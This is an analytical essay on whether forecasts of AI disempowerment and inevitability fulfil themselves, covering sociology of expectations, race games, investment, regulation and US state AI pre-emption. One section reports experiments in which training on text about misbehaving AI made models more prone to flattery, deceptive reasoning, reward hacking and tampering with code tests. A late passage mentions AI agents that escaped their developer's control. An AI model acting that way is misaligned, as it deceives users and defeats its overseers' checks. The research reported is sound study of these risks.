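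Merton, an American sociologist, was mainly interested in racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. After the First World War, many Black workers who were shut out of unions and jobs took work with employers whose staff were on strike. Black strikebreakers almost disappeared from industries where unions later admitted Black workers. Merton took this as evidence that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking.

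In a footnote, Merton described the opposite case, a self-defeating or "suicidal" prophecy, which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. In 1974, for example, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the gases, and the worst losses never happened. Kulveit and colleagues presumably hope for the same result, since they published proposals for preventing the disempowerment they forecast. If they succeed, some people will probably conclude that there was never any danger.

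Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets a stricter standard than Merton's. It requires that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and that at least some of the people involved fail to see that their belief helped cause what happened. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do the same, but they know this, so Biggs does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

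His first condition is hard to meet for AI. Suppose AI becomes cheaper than people at nearly all work and employers automate to save money. Someone who forecast this ten years earlier would have been right without having caused anything. Showing that the forecast was self-fulfilling would require evidence that employers who expected something else would have kept their staff.

Biggs doubts one of Merton's examples on these grounds. White Americans said that Black children were less intelligent and provided worse schools for them, but Biggs suspects the belief was more an excuse for hatred than a reason for providing worse schools. Similarly, an executive who calls redundancies inevitable may have already decided to make them.

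### How an option becomes a necessity

The Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how expectations can make a technical possibility seem unavoidable. Their work helped found the sociology of expectations, the study of what people do by making claims about future technology.

Engineers begin with an option, something that might work. To get money for it, they present it as a promise. Once a funder accepts the promise, keeping it becomes a requirement, with deadlines and a budget, and researchers who fall short have to explain why. Competitors hear of the programme and start their own. By then the technology seems a necessity, though it may have improved very little, and a company or government that stays out has to justify its absence.

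In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) found that promises turned into requirements in this way at several connected levels. One example was the race for high-definition television. Japan's public broadcaster had developed an analogue system and proposed it as a world standard in the 1980s. European governments and manufacturers started a rival programme in 1986, partly to protect their electronics industry. In 1990 an American company proposed a fully digital system, and within three years the Europeans had abandoned theirs. High-definition television did arrive, but fear of losing the race had led Europe to spend heavily on a version that hardly anyone used.

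Promises also help people coordinate. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of TS promises*, observe that a promise can align the expectations of many organisations and so help create a path for the technology. A chip maker is more likely to build a factory if it expects software companies to need the chips, and those companies will plan larger programs if they expect the factory to be built.

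But a promise can also be too vague to act on. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examined two uses of nanotechnology, in electronics and in delivering drugs to the right part of the body. Policymakers found the broad promises persuasive, but nobody had said clearly what customers would want, so companies were reluctant to invest in particular products and each waited for someone else to go first.

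Bareis and Katzenbach argue that bold promises about AI become requirements in national strategies, which might eventually lead to lock-in. But hardly anyone promises disempowerment. Companies promise cheap and capable labour, and the loss of human influence would be a side effect. So the prediction most likely to fulfil itself is that AI will replace people, because investors and employers can profit from that. A warning that people will regret being replaced gives them no such reason to act.

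### When expecting a race starts one

A simple game shows when a forecast can create the competition it describes. Two countries each decide whether to hold back on AI or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. But a country that holds back alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it thinks the rival will race with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Racing is better when 3 − *p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, which means when *p* is above 1/3.

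Suppose each country at first thinks there is a one-in-five chance the other will race. Holding back has an expected payoff of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both hold back and get 4. Then a respected expert predicts a race, and each country raises its estimate to one in two. Racing now has an expected payoff of 2.5 and holding back only 2, so both race, as the expert predicted, and each gets 2 instead of 4.

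The forecast has no effect if the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3. A country then does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both will race even if each is certain that the other would have held back. Reassurance wouldn't help, so the countries would need an agreement that changes the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing alone, for example, would bring back the first game.

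Predictions can also change what countries think the payoffs are. A government that hears that the first country to build superhuman AI will dominate the world may come to value racing alone at 5. A warning that both sides will lose control if both race can instead lower the value governments place on mutual racing. If both governments think mutual racing pays 1 instead of 2, they will race only when *p* is above 1/2. If they think it pays nothing, holding back is at least as good as racing whatever the rival does. Both forecasts are pessimistic, but in this game predicting that the other side will race encourages a race, while predicting that a race will disempower everyone discourages it.

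The second forecast gives a country less reason to hold back if a rival's AI would disempower it anyway. Holding back would then gain the country little unless it persuaded the rival to do the same.

Nobody knows the real payoffs. Governments also have more than two options and can watch each other over time. But much of gradual disempowerment looks like the second game. An employer that can replace a department with cheaper software gains by doing so even if no competitor does, and it doesn't need a forecast to see that.

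### Investment

Forecasts probably affect investment more directly than they affect anything else, because investors decide what to fund based on what they expect to happen. When Mechanize launched in 2025, its founders pointed out that workers earn about $60 trillion a year worldwide. That figure was both a measure of how much human work AI might replace and the size of the company's market.

Money can make a belief come true for a while even if the belief has no other basis. Biggs gives the example of Charles Ponzi's scheme in Boston after the First World War. Ponzi promised a 50 per cent profit in 45 days and paid early investors with money from later ones, which seemed to confirm that the scheme worked. It collapsed because he had no business that could earn the profits.

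In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chip makers came to treat the prediction as a timetable. From the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps so that the makers of equipment, materials and chips could aim for the same dates. The prediction probably made progress faster and steadier, but it could not remove physical limits. The industry stopped updating the international roadmap in 2016 as shrinking components further became harder and more expensive.

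Some AI investment pays for computers and research that make models more capable, so a false forecast that attracts investment could become less false. But investors also respond to what models can already do, so a rise in investment after a bold prediction doesn't show whether they were responding to the prediction or to the models' abilities. Economic historians face a similar problem with bank failures. Biggs describes how they check whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks can explain its collapse, and consider a self-fulfilling panic only if those can't. Researchers could similarly ask how much AI investment remains unexplained after accounting for measured progress and sales.

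### Adoption from fear of being left behind

In a survey of 2,000 chief executives that IBM published in 2025, 64 per cent said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Respondents also reported that only about a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. IBM sells AI services, but these answers do not present AI favourably.

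The survey is good evidence that fear affects what companies buy, but weaker evidence that it leads to lasting automation, because a company can abandon a tool that disappoints. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The following year its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people for the work again.

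Going back is harder once competition has changed what everyone else does. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, suggests this is why some American students feel they need drugs such as Adderall, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders. A student who fears classmates are taking it may take it too, which puts pressure on the next student. If law firms used AI for the same reason, each might regret that the others had started and still be unable to stop.

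### Regulators who hold back

Dotson is mainly concerned with government. He calls technological determinism a "governing mentality", an unexamined set of assumptions that shapes what officials and citizens think they can decide. He describes a vicious circle. If officials believe that technology develops by itself, they will see their job as helping people adapt and leave the important choices to companies. Technology then does seem to outpace politics, which makes the original belief look correct.

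Dotson's historical example is American farming in the mid-twentieth century, when powerful people used the new word "agribusiness" to present large industrial farms as the next stage of progress. He says this helped shift farm policy towards subsidies for corporations and made the disadvantages of industrial farming harder to discuss. Those who now want smaller farms that use fewer chemicals have to compete with businesses that the policy helped to build.

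He describes a newer attitude, "permissionless innovation", which holds that companies should be free to try almost anything unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Its supporters argue that governments should stay out of the way because nobody can know what inventors will come up with, not because the future is fixed. So officials may leave AI alone either because they think its course is certain or because they think it is unpredictable.

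In *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, a commentary on Dotson's article, Hess (2015) objects that ideas alone are not enough of an explanation and that scholars must also consider interests and institutions. In his account, people came to favour light regulation partly because large corporations and conservative donors had spent years paying for think tanks and public relations. Candidates for office in the United States also need wealthy donors before they can appeal to voters. An official might hold back for fear of losing that support, without having any view on where technology is going.

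Dotson anticipated part of this objection and replied that market forces can determine what happens only if people are inclined to let them. That is true of a whole society acting together, but it is little help to one official facing a well-funded lobby.

Neither of them measured how much beliefs about technology affect regulation, and one of Dotson's examples counts against him. In 2015 Tom Wheeler, the chairman of the US communications regulator, spoke of innovators not having to ask anyone's permission, which Dotson takes as a sign of the idea's influence. But Wheeler was arguing for stricter rules on internet providers, which suggests that people can use the same language to support opposite policies. In 2025 the US Senate considered a plan to discourage states from regulating AI for a decade. Supporters warned that state laws would slow the country in its race with China, but the Senate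 removed the plan from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

Merton thought that a self-fulfilling prophecy ends only when people give up the belief that started it, and that education campaigns rarely achieve this. Dotson agrees that facts are not enough. He compares the problem to a Catch-22, because people will not try to control technology until they believe they can, and will not believe it until they have seen it done. He proposes starting small, for instance by letting communities assess new technologies themselves. After Indian villages took over managing their forests, residents increasingly saw protecting the environment as part of who they were.

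He also suggests telling people that the public has gained more control of technology over time, "even if not totally empirically correct". That would use one self-fulfilling prophecy to counter another. It could backfire, because people who discovered the exaggeration would have less reason to trust later claims that they can make a difference.

### Public resignation

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), Nora Draper and Joseph Turow defined digital resignation as what happens when people want to control the information companies have about them but feel unable to. They consider it a reasonable response and think companies encourage it with confusing language. Many Americans, for example, wrongly take the words "privacy policy" to mean that a website will not share their data.

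Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy surveyed 1,506 American internet users in 2015. Some 84 per cent wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65 per cent had come to accept that they had little. They classed the 58 per cent who agreed with both statements as resigned. These answers suggest that many people hand over data because they see no way to refuse, whereas marketers had claimed that people do so because they like the discounts they get in return.

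The survey did not test whether resignation reduces support for laws, and other evidence suggests that the two are separate. In 2020, 56 per cent of California's voters approved a measure to strengthen the state's privacy law. A shopper may want the government to step in because adjusting the settings on every website seems pointless.

Attitudes to AI look similar. In a survey the Pew Research Center published in 2025, about six in ten Americans said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. Yet 58 per cent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating it, while 21 per cent worried that it would go too far.

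Experiments on other subjects suggest that people's reactions to a prediction depend a lot on how certain it sounds. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some participants that a lower speed limit would definitely come into force, and others that it probably would but had a small chance of not doing so. Compared with a control group, people who thought the change was certain became more favourable to it, while those who saw a chance of stopping it became more hostile.

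If people respond to AI in the same way, telling them "nothing can stop this" would make them more accepting, while telling them "this will happen unless we act" would make them resist. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is a warning of the second kind, although a newspaper can easily report it as the first. The comparison is loose because a forecast about AI, unlike a speed limit, has no starting date and no government to enforce it, and many people may not believe it.

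In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured concern but did not track what people did about it. To test directly whether predicting disempowerment makes people resigned to it, researchers could tell one group that it is certain and another that it is avoidable, then ask both to sign a petition or write to a politician.

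### Technologies that were supposed to be inevitable

Experts have often been wrong about which technologies would become dominant. In the 1960s American aviation officials expected airlines to be flying hundreds of supersonic passenger jets by 1990. Boeing raised the cockpit of its 747 so that cargo could go in through the nose, partly because it expected faster aircraft to soon carry most passengers.

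Governments treated supersonic flight as a race. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, and the Soviet Union was working on its own aircraft. President Kennedy announced an American programme in June 1963, the day after Pan American reserved six Concordes. But the planes burned a lot of fuel and made a loud boom. Congress stopped funding the American programme in 1971, after a campaign against the noise, the cost and the possible damage to the atmosphere.

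Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only 14 entered commercial service, with the British and French national airlines, and the last retired in 2003. The United States lost very little by dropping out, and Boeing went on to build more than 1,500 of its slower 747s.

Belief in supersonic travel was enough to get Concorde built, but not to get most airlines to buy it. A forecast of disempowerment could fail in the same way if AI systems attracted enormous investment but proved too expensive or unreliable for employers to adopt.

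Nuclear power fell short in a different way. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by the end of the century, but it had just over 100. A later French design, the EPR, was meant to lead a nuclear revival. Construction of the first one in France began in 2007 with a budget of about €3.3 billion. It started supplying electricity at the end of 2024, twelve years late and at about four times the original budget.

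These failures show that confident predictions and public money do not guarantee that a technology will spread. But we can't tell from them how often such predictions fail, because people also called electricity and the internet unstoppable and were largely right. AI also already has a great many users, which Concorde never had.

### Text about harmful AI and the behaviour of models

Merton thought that self-fulfilling prophecies occur only in human affairs. He wrote that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. Language models are a possible exception, because developers train them on text that includes novels, news articles and research papers predicting that AI will deceive people or seize power. In 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner warned that this material might teach models to behave as it describes.

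This idea is much easier to test than the effects of forecasts on society, because researchers can train otherwise similar models on different text. Nathan Hu, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested it this way in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by a trick instead of doing the task. The researchers wrote one set of documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking and another that said it was not. Neither set contained demonstrations of the behaviour.

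Models trained on the first set became somewhat more likely to flatter users, reason deceptively and tamper with the tests that checked their code. Further training of the kind companies normally give a model before release removed the most serious behaviour, but some subtler effects remained.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues pretrained several language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models' training data differed in how much text it contained about AI and in how that text portrayed AI. The researchers then gave each model scenarios in which an AI had to choose between a safe and a harmful action, and counted how often the model chose the harmful one.

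| Training text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% |
| Ordinary data with extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Data with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Data with extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% |

Later training to make the models helpful and safe reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

This is the clearest evidence in the debate that predictions about AI can affect the outcome, because the researchers chose the training text and could compare the results. But the models were small by commercial standards, and they chose answers in described situations rather than acting with access to real computers. Adding stories about bad AI raised the rate by only six percentage points, perhaps because ordinary data already contains many such stories.

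The finding matters less for gradual disempowerment than for fears that AI will rebel, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence even if AI systems do what their owners ask. It also gives researchers little reason to stop publishing warnings. Developers can remove them from the training data, and in this experiment adding examples of AI behaving well reduced harmful choices much more than removing discussion of AI did.

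## Who gains authority when AI is called inevitable

People can benefit from a prediction long before anyone knows whether it is right. A company that persuades a government that advanced AI is inevitable may get public money, lighter rules or a place on an advisory board, and it may keep them even if its forecast turns out to be wrong.

Critics of the AI industry describe this as legitimation, the process through which people come to accept someone's power as rightful. Companies can have power without it. For example, a town's only water company can raise its prices even if every customer resents it. But a company will probably face fewer complaints and inspections if its customers think it deserves its position.

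To show that calling AI inevitable gives an AI company legitimacy, a researcher would need evidence that the company obtained something, such as money, an exemption from a rule or a part in official decisions. The people who granted it would also have to cite inevitability as one of their reasons. Officials may still cite a popular reason to hide a less respectable one, such as gratitude for campaign donations. Cases in which someone made the same claim and got nothing are therefore as useful as the successes.

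### Two essays by chief executives

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that Altman and Amodei published on their personal websites in autumn 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about 1,000 words long and predicts enormous prosperity. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is roughly ten times as long and imagines AI that cures most diseases, doubles the human lifespan and helps democracy prevail permanently.

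Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which relates a text's wording and omissions to its author's position. He read each essay separately, then looked for what they shared. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, and their leaders write very differently, so he reasoned that any deep similarity probably came more from the companies' position than from the two men's personalities. He found four rhetorical operations in both essays.

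In self-exemption, a writer rejects the role of prophet and then adopts it. Amodei criticised AI leaders who sound like prophets leading their people to salvation, then predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. Teleological naturalization presents AI as the next stage of a history that was already heading towards it. Altman described history as moving from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age", and summed up decades of rival research programmes and investment as "deep learning worked".

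Qualified acknowledgment means admitting a danger but leaving the optimistic forecast unchanged. Altman conceded that AI will change jobs, then compared today's workers to lamplighters, whose work nobody wants back. Implicit indispensability means making a company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Neither Altman's essay nor Amodei's discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice. A reader who wants the cures Amodei describes will conclude that somebody has to build the AI, and Anthropic is the only builder his essay mentions.

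Some of the examples fit poorly. In the passage said to show Altman exempting himself, he admits that AI brings serious risks, which looks more like qualified acknowledgment. He also wrote that the path to the Intelligence Age is paved partly with "human will", which suggests that people have a choice. In his most teleological passage, Amodei writes that humanity was already heading for democracy, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". This claim concerns political values, not the arrival of AI, and it stops short of inevitability.

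Someone could also read Amodei's opening as ordinary caution. Barkett answers that ordinary caution would narrow the predictions that follow it, and Amodei's caution did not narrow his. Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity between the essays. A comparison with another industry would help settle this. If the heads of nuclear fusion companies wrote the same way, the four operations would be typical of founders' essays in general.

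Barkett studied only two essays and has no evidence of how readers responded. He therefore treats the essays as attempts to establish an imaginary, which makes them vanguard visions at most. His study identifies a claim to authority but does not show that anyone accepted it.

In his essay, Altman asked for far more chips and electricity, and warned that AI would otherwise become mostly a tool for the rich. In January 2025 he joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centres, and Trump promised to help the project get electricity. A researcher could ask the officials involved whether Altman's vision of the future influenced that promise.

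### Systems that nobody can explain

A company can also gain authority by claiming that its technology works in ways nobody fully understands. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) examines how people talk about deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Researchers and other observers often call it magical because they cannot fully explain its results, and they also credit it with detecting hidden facts about people very accurately. Campolo and Crawford call this combination enchanted determinism.

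"Determinism" here concerns people more than the course of history. One of their cases is software that supposedly infers sexual orientation from photographs of faces, which treats the trait as something a machine can read. Suppose a bank uses similar software to refuse someone a loan. If the bank says the system is extremely accurate but nobody knows how it works, the customer has a reason to trust the decision but no explanation to dispute.

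Campolo and Crawford draw on the German sociologist Max Weber. He thought that modern people no longer believed in mysterious forces because they assumed they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. Deep learning consists of calculation, yet its experts describe it as mysterious. Campolo and Crawford argue that this mystery shields the people who build these systems from accountability, while the systems give them more power to classify everyone else.

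Talk of magic can also undermine authority. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in 1965 to discredit it, and a Google researcher, Ali Rahimi, later used the same comparison to complain that researchers in the field did not understand their own methods. A company can still be legally liable for harm it cannot explain. After a crash on an international flight, an airline must compensate passengers' families up to a fixed amount even if investigators never find the cause.

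### The argument that ends other arguments

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that criticises the power of large technology companies, makes a similar complaint about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a promise so large and vague can outweigh almost any present harm. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concern about AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. On this reasoning, building more data centres is the best hope for the climate because AGI might solve the problem.

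According to AI Now, companies that promised technical solutions in the past at least had to explain how their products would work. AI Now also argues that talk of AGI changes who counts as an expert. If AGI is about to transform medicine and education, engineers can claim to understand the future of both fields better than the people who work in them. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have campaigned against facial recognition in classrooms.

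AI Now describes a precedent from the 1980s that comes close to meeting the test for legitimation. The Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to advance AI. Its supporters argued for the funding by promising new military capabilities and warning that Japan might dominate the field. They got the money and gained authority, but the programme failed to meet its own goals.

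O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, says that companies and their allies manufacture inevitability through choices about funding, attention and legitimacy. Executives warn that AI could destroy humanity, then present themselves as the only people careful enough to build it. He adds that forecasts of AGI in five to 20 years are near enough to justify investment now but distant enough to delay accountability.

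O'Sullivan's essay is a polemic, and some of his examples weaken it. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order, Britain's AI taskforce and the EU's AI Act to show that governments pay too much attention to hypothetical systems. But the American order and the European law gave the largest developers new duties to report on their models instead of exempting them.

O'Sullivan also discusses November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his staff, and most of the staff had threatened to leave. He concludes that companies abandon talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with their financial interests. If so, their power came mainly from money and employees who were hard to replace, and the rhetoric mattered less than he says elsewhere in the essay.

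Both critics think warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines found no such effect on ordinary readers. Legislators might respond differently because they have limited time and must choose which bills to discuss.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

A dispute over American state laws is a better test because we can follow it from the arguments to the results. Congress has passed few laws on AI, so the states have become the main regulators of AI. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many technology companies want Congress to override, or pre-empt, these laws with a single national standard.

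In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws, in a paper that emphasised competition with China. Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected that July. State officials from both parties had opposed the moratorium. So had Amodei, although it would have left his company, Anthropic, with fewer laws to follow.

Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) begins by linking American leadership in AI to security and "dominance across many domains". It describes a race with adversaries in which American companies must be free from cumbersome regulation to win.

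The order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to contest state AI laws. States with AI rules deemed "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law. It had already said much the same about the president.

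The states responded differently. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department had sued over it. EPIC complained that the new version, which relies mainly on giving people notice, dropped important safety and testing requirements. It is hard to say how much the federal pressure mattered, because no court had ruled on the suits and local businesses had been asking for changes for two years. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

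Congress gradually moved away from what the industry wanted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June. Their bill, introduced in July, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

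Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan then published an outline that would preserve state laws stronger than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month. The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, also asked Congress to preserve the states' authority, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

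The race argument therefore had mixed success. Companies got a task force, a funding threat and a proposed legal theory from Trump, who gave the race as a reason. But he had favoured light regulation since his first week back in office, so he may not have needed persuading. Supporters of pre-emption mostly failed to convince senators and governors.

The order also increased the president's authority. If courts uphold it, future presidents could pressure states over AI, including presidents who want stricter rules than Trump does.

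People who warn about losing a race don't treat the outcome as fixed either. They assume that somebody will build powerful AI but say that American laws could decide who. The trade group CCIA, using its own assumptions, estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of the money would come from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster, so this estimate, too, makes sense only if laws can change the outcome, in this case if state laws can slow adoption considerably.

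By December 2026 CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, was arguing mainly that companies need consistent rules across the country. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a debate between Schruers and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah. Fiefia objected to blocking state laws for three years because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". He was arguing for states to keep their powers on the basis of AI's speed, which companies often cite as a reason for governments not to intervene.

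### Who else gains from a forecast

People who profit from a prediction can still be right. If a firm that sells flood barriers warns that a river will rise, its interest is a reason to check the water level independently, but not to ignore the warning. Governments likewise have to ask both whether AGI is coming and who benefits from belief in it, although O'Sullivan writes that the fundamental question is the second, not the first. Knowing who benefits isn't enough to judge a policy, because one that suits AI companies could still be necessary and one that hurts them could still be foolish.

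Many people who warn of disempowerment also have little to gain from AI companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists no AI company as an employer of its six authors, although one of them, Duvenaud, had earlier worked at Anthropic. O'Sullivan would point to their funding. Donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by rational calculation, have paid for much research on AI risk. A few, such as the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, have also invested in Anthropic. But this money cannot explain every warning about disempowerment.

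Critics of the industry can sound determinist too. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a video called *AI could wipe out the working class*. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine observes that he described AI as a force that no person or organisation controls. Sanders has long opposed large technology companies and wants the government to act, so talk of an uncontrolled technology does not always serve the people who build it.

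An AI company's call for a slowdown is harder to explain as a bid for authority. Amodei's 2026 call to pace frontier AI development, like the earlier letter from AI company employees, is not what a company would say if it only wanted permission to build. But a shared limit could help the companies that propose it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle noted that both Baptists and bootleggers had supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. An AI company could have both kinds of motive, sincerely fearing an accident and also preferring rules that fit its own safety methods.

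Officials who write such rules also need technical advice to decide which models count as advanced, which tests to require and what result is good enough. Few people outside the leading companies know enough to give it, so a government that accepts Amodei's warning will probably ask Anthropic for help. That would give the company a say in those decisions. Governments could reduce this dependence by hiring their own experts and publishing the advice they receive.

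Auditors would gain authority as well, because a belief that AI is dangerous creates demand for people who can test it. Some critics, whose proposals may be good, would also gain standing if governments agreed with them that the future is open. O'Sullivan wants unions, local communities and citizens' assemblies to have real power over AI, and AI Now Institute researchers want officials to listen to people with experience of particular workplaces. Barkett wants scholars from several fields, including his own, to work on how the public could challenge AI companies' visions, and he wants forums where companies must present their interests as commercial ones.

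### Assumptions behind the warnings

Bareis, who co-wrote the study of national AI strategies, later studied academic warnings about AI. In September 2024, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large scholarly databases for articles on AI and existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. They found 233 results and removed duplicates and articles that only touched on the subject, which left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

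Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treated AI as a rival to humans and judged its progress by games and benchmarks. Many also assumed that dangerous AI would be conscious or self-aware, usually without explaining how software could become so. Authors tended to switch from AI to AGI without defining AGI, and very few discussed the chips, money, electricity or politics that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues see this as technological determinism because it makes AI seem to advance by itself.

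In their review, Bareis and colleagues also criticise numerical forecasts. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another suggests that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI could fall to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures look objective and so turn "authors" into "experts", whose forecasts seem to demand action. Many of these numbers come from judgement rather than measurement, and the gap between these two estimates should make readers cautious. Still, giving a number makes it easier for others to see later how wrong a forecast was.

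People who warn about AI have gained some authority. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the president of the European Commission later repeated its words in a speech. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement, became chair of one of the working groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He is also among the most cited computer scientists in the world, so the EU had other reasons to choose him. The Center helped draft a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

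Bareis and colleagues also say that the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk into American policy. But Andreessen has attacked warnings about existential risk for years, and the administration has mainly used its orders on AI to try to remove restrictions. The review seems to treat everyone who expects very powerful AI as part of one campaign, although some of them want to regulate it and others don't want to be regulated.

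The reviewers rarely say how many of the 81 papers made each assumption, so readers can't tell whether a weakness appeared in 20 papers or 60. They also acknowledge that the two databases leave out part of the literature and that critical scholars seem to publish elsewhere. They conclude that the futures in these papers are mostly speculative and that policymakers should not prioritize them. But a weak argument for a danger does not make the danger unlikely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped their developer's control, whether or not they were conscious.

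*Gradual Disempowerment* came out four months after the search and avoids several of these faults. Kulveit and colleagues write at length about wages, taxes and the state, and they do not assume that AI will be conscious or hostile. But they do assume that it will become cheaper and better than people at nearly all work. David Thorstad, a philosopher whose paper is in the sample, argues that resources and the laws of physics will limit AI progress. If he is right about chips or electricity, employers might need people for much longer than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

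Bareis and colleagues also praise a paper by Leggett, one of the few they thought had taken society seriously. It compares uncontrollable AI to the capitalist economy, describing the corporate market as a machine that can already manipulate people and has a single goal, a return on capital. The forecast by Kulveit and colleagues is similar, because it also describes people losing influence through ordinary competition.
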